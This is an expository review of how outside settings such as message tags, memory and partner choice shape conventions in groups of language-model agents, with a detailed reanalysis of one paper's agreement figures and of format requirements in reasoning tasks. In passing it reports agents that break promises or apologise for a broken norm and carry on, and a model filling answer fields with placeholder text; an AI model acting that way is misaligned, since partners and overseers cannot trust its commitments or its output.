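# Model-agnostic control knobs for multi-agent AI systems: what minimal structure can and cannot do

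## What a control knob is and how conventions among agents are measured

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, each driven by a language model, that act on the same task or in the same environment. Each program, or agent, reads text (instructions, messages, files, a record of earlier events) and writes text that other software turns into an action. Agents whose work has to fit together need common ways of naming things, formatting data and ordering steps, and in many systems nobody sets these in advance. A control knob is a setting that a designer can change from outside the agents to shift how the group behaves, such as the format of messages or the number of past encounters each agent sees.

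Agents that edit the same code at the same time can make sensible choices that don't work together. For example, one agent might write a function that looks up a record and returns a list, while another writes code that calls the function and expects a dictionary. The two edits merge without a conflict, and then the program fails. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to illustrate ParallACT, a set of 155 tasks in which two agents receive separate requests for the same code. On tasks whose two halves must share an interface, a single agent running Claude Opus 4.8 and given both requests succeeded 86% of the time. Two agents working in parallel, neither aware of the other, succeeded 57% of the time. The researchers reviewed the failed runs by hand and found that in 53% of the failures on these tasks,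 the edits merged and then broke over a name, a data shape or a function's signature (the inputs it accepts).

It is much less clear how often this happens in ordinary work, since ParallACT contains only tasks that demand coordination. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) found such interference in 97% of runs on tasks constructed for the purpose, but in only one of 834 runs on pairs of real, already merged changes to the Django web framework. Human reviewers had probably settled most clashes before those changes were merged. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that hand out work to sub-agents. In one case, a sub-agent returned file permissions as an integer while another sub-agent's tests expected strings such as "755". But a missing agreement about interfaces accounted for only 5 of the 804 failure instances in the paper's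 catalogue.

### What makes something a convention

Either the list or the dictionary would have worked, and nothing in the problem favours one over the other. Each agent scores 1 if both choose the same structure and 0 if they differ. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning neither agent can do better by switching alone.

The philosopher David Lewis built the standard account of convention on problems of this kind in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regularity in a group's behaviour in some recurring situation is a convention if:

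1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do;
5. some incompatible regularity exists that everyone would prefer all to follow, on the same proviso.

All of this must also be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

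A convention is arbitrary in the sense that there must be an alternative the group could have settled on instead. The situation must also recur. Two coding agents that meet once have a coordination problem but no convention. A convention forms only when they, or agents like them, face the same choice repeatedly and each comes to expect a particular answer.

Lewis's full definition is too demanding for language models, which often have no information about the rest of their group, and philosophers have attacked the common-knowledge clause even for people. A weaker definition survives these objections and can be measured in experiments: a convention is one of several equally workable ways of acting that a group follows because its members expect each other to follow it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes testing whether several outcomes were possible by running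 the group many times from similar starting conditions and seeing whether it settles on different ones. If it never does, something other than the group's history is fixing the result. Agents writing Python, for example, all capitalize "True" because no other spelling would run. Many cases fall in between, and some philosophers treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends on how likely an outcome is to arise and to persist.

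Matching is only one form of coordination. *Convention for One* (2026) contrasts it with complementary games, in which the players succeed by doing different things, as when one dancer steps forward and the other steps back. Deciding which agent edits a file first is a complementary game. The agents need a shared way to choose different actions, which a shared name does not give them.

### The naming game, step by step

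The usual laboratory model of convention is the naming game, in which randomly paired agents succeed if they use the same name for a thing. *A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary* (Steels, 1995) describes an early version, in which simulated agents on a grid invented words for one another and for relations such as "front" and "left". The better a word had worked for an agent, the less likely the agent was to change it. In one run with five agents, there was hardly any consensus after 200 conversations. After 300 more, all five used the same word for one of the agents, and four of the five agreed on a few other words.

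Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, stripped the game down to agents that keep no record of how well each word has done. Every agent starts with an empty list of words. Then, in each round:

1. The software picks two agents at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
2. The speaker says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
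3. If the hearer already has that word, the round succeeds, and both agents delete every other word they hold.
4. If the hearer lacks the word, the round fails, and the hearer adds it to its list.

Here are three rounds with four agents, A to D, that need a word for a finished task. The last four columns show each agent's list after the round.

| Round | Speaker to hearer | Word | Result | A | B | C | D |
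|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | done | failure | done | done | empty | empty |
| 2 | C to B | closed | failure | done | done, closed | closed | empty |
| 3 | B to A | done | success | done | done | closed | empty |

Chance events like B's choice of word in round 3 decide which word wins. B held two words and happened to say "done". If B had said "closed", A would have stored that word too, and "closed" would now lead by three holders to two.

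The example also shows that an agreement figure means little unless readers know what the researchers counted. After round 3, half of the agents use "done", so agreement is 50% by that count. Only one of the six possible pairs of agents shares a word, so agreement among pairs is 17%. The success rate so far is one round in three.

If left undisturbed, this game always ends in consensus. From any state, there is a probability of at least p > 0 that one agent will spend the next 2(N − 1) rounds (six, for four agents) speaking twice to each of the others, using the same word every time. Everyone then holds only that word. The chance that the group has still not reached consensus after k stretches of that length is therefore at most (1 − p)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. The proof can't be used to estimate how long consensus takes. In simulations, Baronchelli and colleagues found that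 the number of rounds needed grows roughly as N to the power 3/2, so doubling the group multiplies the rounds by about 2.8. They also found that the success rate stays low for a long time and then rises steeply, more so in larger groups.

### The version for language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, kept the random pairing and replaced the rules for updating a word list with a prompt. In their main experiment 24 agents chose from ten letters. Each prompt gave an agent:

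- the allowed names, in an order shuffled afresh for every agent and every encounter;
- the payoffs, +100 points to both players for a match and −50 to both for a mismatch;
- the agent's last five encounters, with its own choice, its partner's choice and the points, plus its running score;
- an instruction to maximise its own points, and a fixed format for the answer, with the chosen name first and the reason after it.

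Both agents choose at once, so there is no speaker or hearer. The prompt describes a 100-round game against a single "Player 2" and does not mention a population, although the partner changes from one encounter to the next. The researchers tested four models, all now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Groups built on each model reached a shared name.

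Two differences from the classical game affect what a knob can do. First, the model supplies the rule for learning from an encounter. In a two-name game, Llama-3.1 agents that had matched in their first encounter repeated the name 99.4% of the time, and those that had failed switched 97.3% of the time. Nobody programmed this behavior, and another model may behave differently. Second, the group can leave a consensus, which it cannot do in the classical game. A language model draws its reply at random from a range of possible replies, so an agent can always produce a different name. Researchers therefore need a threshold for consensus. When Ashery and colleagues tested whether a group had flipped to a new name, they required 95% of the last 3N encounters (72 for 24 agents) to succeed.

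Anagnou and Salge object that the experimenters supply the agents' motive, a problem that applies to most experiments of this type. Agents told that they score points for matching will tend to match. An agent that handles a firm's purchasing may have no score, only an instruction to get a good deal and a trained habit of helping whoever it deals with. A knob that works when the score is explicit could have a weaker or different effect when it is not.

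### What the knobs act on

The set-up above has several places where a designer can step in without touching the model.

- The message. A schema is a fixed format that every message must follow, such as a tag with one named field.
- The sampling of the reply. A model gives each possible next word a probability, and a setting called temperature makes the draw from those probabilities more or less random.
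- The memory, that is, how many past encounters the prompt shows and what it records about them.
- The choice of partner. Agents can meet at random across the whole group, or only their neighbours in a network.
- The order of action. Agents can choose simultaneously, or one can move first while the other sees the result.
- Roles and written rules, such as a line of the prompt that makes one agent responsible for names.

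Mediratta and colleagues similarly divide coordination between coding agents into the schedule, what each agent can observe, how agents communicate, and the rule for combining their finished work. The combination rule is not in the list above because it acts on results after the agents have made their choices. For Claude Opus 4.8, a model trained to resolve merge conflicts gave no significant gain over simpler ways of merging.

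### What a knob might deliver

"Better coordination" can mean four separate things: faster agreement, more agreement, a say in which convention wins, and a convention that lasts.

Speed is the number of rounds, or the amount of text, that a group needs to reach a given level of agreement. The amount of agreement is the level at which the group stops changing. If experimenters stop every run at round 300 while the slower groups are still climbing, a knob that only increases speed will also seem to raise the final level. In the classical game, no knob could raise the final level, because every undisturbed group ends at 100%. Language-model groups can stall short of that, so whether a knob can raise their final level is an open question, and settling it requires long runs.

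To show that a knob influences which convention wins, researchers have to repeat the game many times and count how often each convention wins. The fair comparison is with the same group without the knob, rather than with even odds, because groups of language models show collective bias, a tendency to settle on one option more often than their members' separate preferences would predict. A group can also agree quickly and completely on a poor choice, such as an ambiguous date format, and researchers who measure only agreement would count that as a success.

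Whether a convention lasts depends on what happens when the designer removes the constraint, new agents arrive, or some agents refuse to follow it. The standard measure for the last case is the critical mass, the smallest group of unyielding agents that overturns an established convention.

### Two senses of "model-agnostic"

The phrase "model-agnostic control knob" comes from *SIGN* (Zhang and Woisetschläger, 2025), which applies it to a message schema. The phrase can mean two things, one a much stronger claim than the other.

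A knob is model-agnostic in use if a designer can apply it to any language model without retraining the model or having access to its weights (the numbers set during training). A message tag qualifies because it requires only a line of instructions and a small program to read the replies. Most changes to memory, pairing, order and roles also qualify. This is convenient for anyone who has to combine models from different companies, and showing that a knob is model-agnostic in this sense requires hardly any evidence.

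A knob is model-agnostic in effect if it changes group behaviour in the same direction, and by a similar amount, whichever model the agents run on. This has to be tested, and a knob's being easy to apply is not evidence for it. The message tag casts some doubt on it, since the tag increased agreement a lot on one small model and much less on another. Effects can be expected to differ in general, because a knob changes what an agent reads or how its reply is sampled, and the agent's response to that change depends on the model.

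### Four tests for apparent control

Control is only apparent when a measured improvement is an artifact of the measurement, hides unchanged dispositions in the agents, or disappears when the model or the conditions change. Four questions help detect such cases.

Measured agreement can rise just because messages become easier to read. Suppose twelve agents all choose "done", but four of them put the word in a sentence that the scoring program cannot decode. Measured agreement is 8 out of 12, or 67%. Requiring each agent to tag its choice raises this to 100%, although no agent has changed its choice. Readable messages are useful, particularly when the receiver is a program, but they are not a new convention. Careful researchers rescore the free-text replies by hand or report how many replies the program could not decode in each condition.

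*Do the agents' underlying preferences match their visible choices?* A preference here is only the probability that a model picks each name. Researchers can estimate it by asking the model many times with an empty memory, as Ashery and colleagues did up to 10,000 times per model. If a rule makes agents say "closed" but the model still strongly prefers "done", the agents may return to "done" as soon as the rule is removed. Stated agreement can also be misleading. Anagnou and Salge warn that an agent may apologise for breaking a norm and then carry on as before, and *CooperBench* (2026), an earlier study of paired coding agents, lists unkept promises among its types of failure. In ParallACT, 74% of the conversations on interface-sharing tasks reached a concrete agreement on names, signatures or who would edit what, but a message channel raised joint success only from 57% to between 63% and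 77%, depending on the set-up. The agents often tried to keep their agreements, so bad faith does not seem to be the explanation, but they read only 21–23% of messages before making their first edit.

Researchers can test whether an agreement survives disturbance by adding newcomers with no memory of the game, planting agents that stick to another name, shortening the agents' memories, or lifting the constraint and letting play continue. Steels added newcomers in 1995, and they picked up the existing vocabulary. Agreement that collapses when the constraint is lifted may still be useful to a designer who can enforce the constraint permanently.

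To check whether an effect holds across models, researchers should repeat the test on at least one model from a different family, keeping the group size, names and number of rounds the same. They should compare the size of the effect as well as its direction, and check how well each model does without the knob. If a group already reaches 95% agreement without it, the knob can add at most five points, so a small gain is weak evidence either way.

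## A fixed message tag in a naming game

A message tag is close to the lightest constraint a designer can put on a group of agents. Zhang and Woisetschläger tested one in SIGN and reported up to 5.8 times higher agreement. Between groups with equal memory, the tag raised measured agreement about twofold, and some of that increase may have come from free-text replies that the program could not read.

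### How the game runs

Groups of 12 or 24 agents choose among 12 names, C1 to C12, over 300 rounds with random pairing. In the main experiments, every agent runs on Phi-3 Mini 4K Instruct, a small Microsoft model from 2024. The temperature is 0.7, and each reply stops after 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), even if unfinished. Each configuration has three runs, which differ only in the random seed.

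There are three conditions:

- In the first, agents write free text and remember nothing.
- In the second, they write free text, and the prompt shows their last K encounters, with K set to 5 or 10. It records only what the partners said.
- In the third, they have the same memory and must reply in the form `@say {name: C7}`.

A round in the tagged condition goes like this:

1. The program pairs two agents, and each writes a message.
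2. The program searches each message for the tag and takes the name from it.
3. An agent that got the tag wrong has one more try, with a short reminder.
4. If the second try fails too, the program looks for a name anywhere in the text.
5. If it finds none, it uses a fallback.
6. If the two names differ, an agent adopts its partner's name with probability α.

The paper's pseudocode and text conflict on step 5. In the pseudocode, an unreadable reply leaves the agent with no name for that round, but in the text, the program gives the agent a random valid name and marks the reply as non-compliant. For free-text agents, the program searches for a valid name, but the paper mentions no retry.

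### The copying rule

In step 6, the program uses a random draw, not the language model, to determine whether an agent gives way after a mismatch. Rules like this can produce agreement without any language model. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) mentions the classic voter model, in which agents copy one another, among the simple random rules that can bring order to a group.

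How much the rule could do by itself depends on details that the paper leaves open. Suppose that one pair plays per round, that each of two mismatched agents makes its own random draw, and that an agent keeps its name until the rule changes it. If both agents adopt, they swap names and still disagree. If neither does, nothing changes. They end up with the same name only if exactly one adopts, which has probability 2α(1 − α). For N agents that all start with different names, the expected number of rounds until everyone agrees is then

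(N − 1)² / (2α(1 − α)).

With 12 agents and α = 0.5, this gives 242 rounds, fewer than the 300 in the experiment. By round 300, an average of more than 90% of the agents would share a name, even with no calls to a language model.

The tagged Phi-3 groups reached 60–65%. Either the rule did not constrain the agents this tightly, or the model's replies kept breaking up agreement that the rule had produced. For instance, the rule might only add an adopted name to the agent's memory, so the model could still give a different name in the next round.

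The same formula may explain why Zhang and Woisetschläger found that agreement fell slightly as α rose in both conditions with memory, even though one would expect agents that give way more readily to agree sooner. A higher α produces more swaps, so the chance that a mismatch ends in a match falls from 50% at α = 0.5 to 37.5% at 0.75 and 18% at 0.9. This is a much steeper fall than the one they observed, though, so the formula can be only part of the explanation. The prediction also depends on which values they used, and the paper is inconsistent here too: the text lists 0.99 as the highest α, while the figure shows 0.9.

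### Where the 5.8 comes from

The table gives every agreement figure in the paper for the Phi-3 groups, as the mean and standard deviation of three runs. The last column, which is not in the paper, divides the tagged result by the free-text result for the same memory and group size.

| Memory (K) | Agents | Tag | Free text | Tag ÷ free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12 | not run | 0.111 ± 0.048 | – |
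| none | 24 | not run | 0.125 ± 0.042 | – |
| 5 | 12 | 0.611 ± 0.293 | 0.278 ± 0.127 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 24 | 0.556 ± 0.064 | 0.292 ± 0.042 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.639 ± 0.096 | 0.333 ± 0.144 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 24 | 0.588 ± 0.085 | 0.295 ± 0.039 | 2.0 |

The headline 5.8-fold increase in agreement (0.639 / 0.111) is between untagged agents with no memory and tagged agents that remember ten encounters, so it combines the effects of memory and the tag. Going from no memory to ten encounters multiplied free-text agreement by 3.0 (0.333 / 0.111). Adding the tag then multiplied agreement by 1.9 (0.639 / 0.333), so memory contributed more to the increase than the tag did.

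With equal memory, the tag added between 26 and 33 percentage points, still a large effect for one line of instructions. But the experiment did not include a tagged group without memory. Agents without memory cannot learn from their partners' messages, so such a group would have shown how much the tag raises the score before any learning.

The 5.8 figure in SIGN is a ratio of agreement levels, not speeds. De Nobili and colleagues, who explain naming games through two rates at which a listener accepts known and unknown words, incorrectly cite SIGN as showing that a schema can speed up convergence by up to 5.8 times.

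### Fewer tokens

To measure speed, Zhang and Woisetschläger counted the tokens a group needed to reach a given level of agreement. Tagged groups reached 50% agreement with about a tenth of the tokens free-text groups used. For 60%, they needed nearly a hundred times fewer tokens than free-text groups with memory, and free-text groups without memory never reached that level. Only tagged groups reached 70%, using slightly more tokens than they needed for 60%.

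Shorter messages must account for part of this. A tagged reply takes perhaps ten tokens, while a free-text reply can use up to the limit of 32, so length alone could explain a factor of about three. The rest would have to come from needing fewer messages.

These results are hard to reconcile with the agreement figures. Free-text groups with memory peaked near 30% agreement on average, and groups without memory stayed below 20%, yet both have a token count for reaching 50%. A group might have reached 50% briefly and fallen back, or the token counts might come from other settings or another measure of agreement. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy or how runs that never reached a threshold enter the average. If the chart leaves them out, the counts describe only the more successful runs.

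### The single runs behind the averages

Neither version of the paper defines "agreement". The natural reading is the share of agents that use the group's most common name, which can be checked against the published numbers. If agreement in each run is a whole number of agents divided by 12, the mean of three runs must be a whole number divided by 36, and only certain standard deviations are possible.

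Take 0.611 ± 0.293. A mean of 0.611 is 22/36, so the three runs add up to 22 agents. The only three whole numbers with that sum and that standard deviation are 4, 7 and 11. In the same way, 0.111 ± 0.048 can only be 1, 1 and 2. Most of the table can be rebuilt like this:

| Agents | Memory (K) | Free text, no memory | Free text, memory | Tag, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 1, 1, 2 | – | – |
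| 24 | 0 | 2, 3, 4 | – | – |
| 12 | 5 | – | 2, 3, 5 | 4, 7, 11 |
| 24 | 5 | – | 6, 7, 8 | 12, 13, 15 |
| 12 | 10 | – | 2, 5, 5 or 3, 3, 6 | 7, 7, 9 |
| 24 | 10 | – | no fit | no fit |

Eight of the ten cells fit, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because for 12 agents only about one three-decimal mean in 28 corresponds to a whole number of agents. The two cells for 24 agents with a memory of ten don't fit. They may average over more runs or over several rounds, or contain an error. The fit shows only that the score counts whole agents, not that the runs were scored by the most common name.

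If the rebuilt runs are accurate, the tagged groups with a mean of 0.611 include one run in which 11 of 12 agents agreed and another in which only 4 did, fewer than in the best free-text run with the same memory. The "modest increase" from K = 5 to K = 10 in tagged groups of 12 is one additional agent across three runs, from 22 to 23. Only two of the nine rebuilt tagged runs ended with at least 70% of the agents in agreement, so the token count for 70% is probably based on very few runs.

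The difference between tagged and untagged groups is still unlikely to be luck. In two of the three comparisons that can be rebuilt, every tagged run beat every free-text run, which would happen one time in 20 if the tag made no difference. In the third, the tagged runs had 4, 7 and 11 against 2, 3 and 5 for free text, and a result at least this lopsided would happen two times in 20. The chance of all three results together is one in 4,000. So the tag raised the score, but it is unclear what the score measures.

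### Unreadable replies

The free-text groups without memory scored lower than they would have by guessing. If 12 agents each pick one of 12 names at random, the most common name will have about 2.9 users on average, or 24%. In the three rebuilt runs, the most common name had 1, 1 and 2 users. A count of 1 means that no two agents chose the same name, which happens about 0.005% of the time with random picks. One of the runs with 24 agents has the same problem. Its count of 2 would require each of the 12 names to have exactly two users, which has a probability of about two in a million by chance.

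If the model produces one name more often than others, the low count is even harder to explain, because agents would then match more often. Either some names must be missing, or agreement must have been measured by something other than the most common name.

Missing names would easily explain it. If the program could read only three of the 12 replies in a round but still divided by 12, the score would be 1 out of 12 whenever the three names all differed, which happens 76% of the time with random names. This is plausible because of the 32-token limit. An agent that first greets its partner and explains its approach may run out of tokens before it names anything. An agent with a tag to fill in starts with the name, and it has a second try if it gets the tag wrong.

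The fallback could widen the gap further. If unreadable tagged replies became random valid names, as the text says, a tagged group in which every reply failed would still score around 24%, more than twice the free-text baseline of 11%. If the pseudocode is right instead, this advantage disappears. The paper alone doesn't establish which version ran, how the program computed agreement or how it counted undecoded replies. The code would resolve all three points, and Zhang and Woisetschläger say it is in a repository named schema-induced-games-for-naming.

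These choices can change a result a good deal. Suppose six of 12 free-text agents write "C3", two write other names, and four write something the program can't decode. If unreadable replies count as disagreement, agreement is 6/12, or 50%. If the program leaves them out, it is 6/8, or 75%. If the program replaces them with random names, agreement averages 53%.

Evaluations of single models use all three methods. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves unreadable answers out of its accuracy figures. They made up only 1.3% of a hand-checked sample, so excluding them has little effect. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) dropped 17% of responses on average, including some whose content was right. *ABCD* (2026) replaces unreadable answers with random ones. Its main reading rule worked on more than 95% of outputs for most models but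 on only 70–80% for two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting quirks such as missing spaces.

The closest evidence on whether Phi-3 Mini was likely to write so many unreadable replies comes from *BERT-as-a-Judge*. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end each answer with "Final answer:" and then the answer itself. On six multiple-choice tests, which resemble choosing a name from a list, the program could not read 5% to 47% of the answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, depending on the test. For Phi-4 mini, a successor to Phi-3 Mini, the range was 0–3%. The larger Phi-4 stayed below 1%, even though Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) lists strict formatting among that model's weaknesses.

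This counts somewhat against the idea that Phi models' replies are especially hard to read. But the models in that study had up to 2,048 tokens and a required closing line, while the free-text agents in SIGN had 32 tokens and no required format. Unreadable replies are still the simplest explanation for scores below chance, but nobody has shown that this explanation is correct.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also found that a program can parse an answer and still misjudge it. Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points of accuracy on multiple-choice tests under automatic scoring, and only 0.5 of those points came from replies that the program could not parse. The rest came from comparing the extracted text with the correct answer. In a naming game, a program that expected only "C7" could similarly misjudge a reply such as "C7, as my partner suggested".

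Newer models still have this problem. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports 235 invalid replies from GPT-5.4 and 183 from GPT-5.4-mini, all of which contained two or more JSON objects (blocks of structured data) where the program expected one. The fault depended on how the requests reached the model. The same fifty requests to GPT-5.4-mini produced no such replies through OpenAI's own interface, but seven and eight in two trials through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models.

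Invalid replies also changed how much coordination there seemed to be. In one set of GPT-5.4-mini runs, the agents coordinated in 22 of the 30 valid runs (73%). In 23 of all 50 launched runs (46%), an agent read something that another agent had stored. These measures differ slightly, but the first alone would make coordination look much more common.

### How a readable message could really help

Readability can distort the measurement of agreement, but it can also be a real cause of agreement. Agents learn from their memory of what partners said, and clean tags are easier to learn from than half-finished sentences. Zhang and Woisetschläger explain their result this way, arguing that the tag makes proposals less ambiguous, limits drift from the variety of natural language, and gives each agent a steadier basis for its memory. The explanation is reasonable, but they did not measure any of these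 three effects separately.

A tag could also raise agreement through the copying rule. When a partner's reply is unreadable, the program has no name to copy in step 6. A tag would supply the name more often, which would raise agreement even if the agents learned nothing from each other. This effect would help a designer who builds such a rule into a real system, but it would be little evidence about other systems, and most agents have no such rule.

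Writing the tag might also change which name an agent picks. A model that must fill in the field straight away may fall back on a favourite such as C1 more often than a model that writes a sentence first. If all the agents share that favourite, they will agree without having formed a convention, because no other outcome was likely. Zhang and Woisetschläger don't report which names won or whether the order of the names varied between prompts, so this possibility is open too.

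### Llama and mixed groups

The preprint's appendix contains the only tests on a second model. Groups of 12 agents running on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small model from Meta, played with K = 5 and α = 0.75. They reached about 0.75–0.80 with the tag and about 0.65–0.70 without it, a difference of roughly one agent per group.

| Model (12 agents, K = 5) | Free text with memory | Tag | Gain in points | Ratio |
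|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.278 | 0.611 | 33 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65–0.70 | 0.75–0.80 | about 10 | about 1.15 |

The Llama groups had less room to improve, which accounts for some of the contrast. The tag closed about 46% of the distance to full agreement for Phi-3 and about 31% for Llama, so the two effects are closer by this measure than in raw points. However, three runs per condition are too few to establish a difference of this size for Llama.

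Surprisingly, Llama's free-text groups did about equally well with and without memory. Agents that remember nothing can't pick up a name from their partners. If two thirds of them still agree, probably either the model strongly favours one of the 12 names or the copying rule produces the agreement. Either way, most of the agreement in these groups had little to do with what the agents remembered of each other's messages. Llama's free-text replies may also have been easier to read than Phi-3's, which would explain both the high baseline and the small gain from the tag.

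Zhang and Woisetschläger built the mixed population from six Phi-3 agents and six Llama agents. Tagged groups again did better than free-text groups, but the runs stopped at 100 rounds for lack of time. The free-text groups may still have been improving then, so the result is stronger evidence about speed than about the final level.

The evidence that the tag is model-agnostic in its effect, and not only in its use, comes from two small models and one mixture. The effect had the same direction in all three but varied in size. Zhang and Woisetschläger's shorter version, published as a student abstract in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, omits the Llama and mixed experiments but keeps the phrase "model-agnostic".

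They acknowledge several other limits and call for tests with larger groups, name lists of other lengths, different and looser schemas, and mixtures of more than two model families. They also ask whether a tag makes the agents' replies less varied and whether this would hurt performance on broader tasks. Fixed formats can hurt a model's performance when it has to reason, and a game of picking names would not reveal this.

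### Separating readability from agreement

If the old transcripts survive, the easiest check is to count the undecoded replies in each condition and have people read a sample of them, which requires no new runs. If most of the undecoded free-text replies name the group's leading option, the tag mainly improved the scoring. If they contain no name, the free-text agents failed to make a choice within 32 tokens.

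A new experiment could go further by varying what an agent writes separately from what its partner reads:

| | Partner reads a sentence | Partner reads a tag |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent writes a sentence** | Ordinary free text | The program turns the sentence into a tag |
| **Agent writes a tag** | The program turns the tag into a sentence | Ordinary tagged messages |

All four groups would need the same memory, retry procedure and treatment of unreadable replies, with a token limit high enough for a full sentence. The copying rule should be off, so that any agreement comes from the agents. A stronger language model could extract each agent's choice from its reply, and people could check a sample. The researchers would report the share of unreadable replies for each group.

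If the tag only helps the scoring program, the four groups will show about the same agreement when a careful reader scores them. If it helps agents learn from each other, groups whose members read tags will do better, regardless of what they write. If writing the tag changes which name an agent chooses, groups whose members write tags will do better, regardless of what they read. A fifth group, with tags but no memory, would show whether the agents already favour the same name, because they could agree only if they did.

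Three runs per group would be too few. Based on the spread among the Phi-3 groups of 12 with memory, six runs per group would usually be enough to detect a gain of 30 points, but detecting a gain of 10 points, like the one for Llama, would take about 50. Including the two small models from SIGN would connect the results to the original study, and including at least one recent large model would show whether the tag still matters when agents write clear sentences without it. After round 300, the program could drop the tag requirement and let each group continue in free text, with the same reader scoring every reply. A group that had formed a convention should then keep using the name it had settled on.

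## Requiring a structured format in reasoning tasks

Zhang and Woisetschläger left open whether a schema would limit agents in tasks broader than the naming game. Experiments on single answers, mostly to mathematics and logic problems, partly address this question. When a format was required, the effect ranged from no loss to a loss of more than a third of a model's correct answers. Most of the loss disappears if the model reasons before it fills in the fields.

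### Three ways to impose a format

Suppose an agent must report the length of a meeting as the JSON object `{"minutes": 30}`.

1. **Asking in the prompt.** The designer adds "Reply only in the form {"minutes": number}". The model may comply, or it may write "Sure! The meeting lasts 30 minutes", which a program expecting JSON can't read.
2. **Checking and retrying.** A program tests the reply, rejects the sentence above and sends it back with an error message. The model then tries again.
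3. **Constrained decoding.** Software steps in while the model is writing. Say the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 as its first token, an opening brace 0.3, and everything else 0.1. The software sets every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the rest, so the brace goes from 0.3 to 1. Once the model has written `{"minutes":`, only a number can follow, but 180 passes as easily as 30.

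The first two methods can be used with any model that can follow instructions. Constrained decoding is only partly model-agnostic even in this sense, because it needs control over how the model's tokens are chosen, and users of a closed model depend on what its provider offers. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) lists 245 schemas that providers' structured-output modes rejected, more than half of them because of limits on size or compilation.

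### Two studies from 2024

In *Beyond Natural Language*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024) added a line to the prompt encouraging models to reason in a format other than prose, such as a table, a list or logical notation. They report average gains across five reasoning tasks of 5.4 points for GPT-3.5, 5.7 for Gemini Pro and 3.3 for GPT-4, although the averages in their table imply gains of 4.9, 4.7 and 2.3. They also split the information needed to answer a question between two agents. When GPT-4 sent the first message, a similar instruction cut the tokens exchanged by 9% to 73%, and the answers were as good or better.

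The average rose for all three models, though GPT-4 got slightly worse on one task. Chen and colleagues call the gains evidence of "model-agnostic robustness". But these models chose a format to suit the problem, whereas a designer who fixes a schema usually chooses it to suit the program that reads the messages, so the effect could be quite different.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested formats that the models had not chosen. On grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 76% correct in free text to 49% when the prompt required JSON with named fields. Llama 3 8B fell from 75% to 49%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87% to 23%, but 60% of its JSON answers failed to parse, which may explain most of that drop. Parsing failures can't explain the drop for GPT-3.5 Turbo, because its JSON almost always parsed.

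The order of the fields mattered too. When the task was to join the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's JSON mode put the answer before the reason every time, so it answered before doing any reasoning. Restricting the format sometimes helped on classification tasks. Gemini, for example, got better at choosing among 49 possible diagnoses.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected to Tam and colleagues' methods. Kurt writes for .txt, which sells structured-generation software, but the objections are easy to check. The free-text and JSON prompts were different, and one JSON prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON or the field names. Tam and colleagues had also used a second language model to extract the answers. When Kurt rescored one recorded set of free-text answers from Llama 3 8B, a strict search pattern marked 35% correct, the second model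 marked 57%, and a looser set of patterns, written after reading the misses, marked 61%.

With a clearer prompt and a worked example, Llama 3 8B scored 73% on the last-letter task when asked for JSON and 77% when constrained decoding enforced JSON, against 66% in free text. These results cover only one old model on one easy task. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) agrees with the criticisms but still reaches the conclusion in its title.

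### Whether the request or the enforcement does the damage

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten newer models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, with four formats. When the prompt requested a format, all six open-weight models lost accuracy on average, by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Of the four closed models, GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained 1.2 to 2.5 points.

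Adding constrained decoding to a prompt that already requested the format made little further difference to the open-weight models. Lee and colleagues found a significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of these the request alone was enough to produce it. GPT-5.4 nano was an exception among the closed models. Its accuracy fell by 59 points when the software forced it to answer mathematics problems in XML, another notation for labelled fields. It had started filling the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints".

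*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes most of the accuracy loss to enforcing the format. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, and enforcing it then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. These results conflict less with those of Lee and colleagues than they seem to. On Qwen3-8B, the only model in both studies, Lee and colleagues also found a modest extra loss from enforcing JSON, of 2 to 7 points depending on the task. They didn't test Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest loss.

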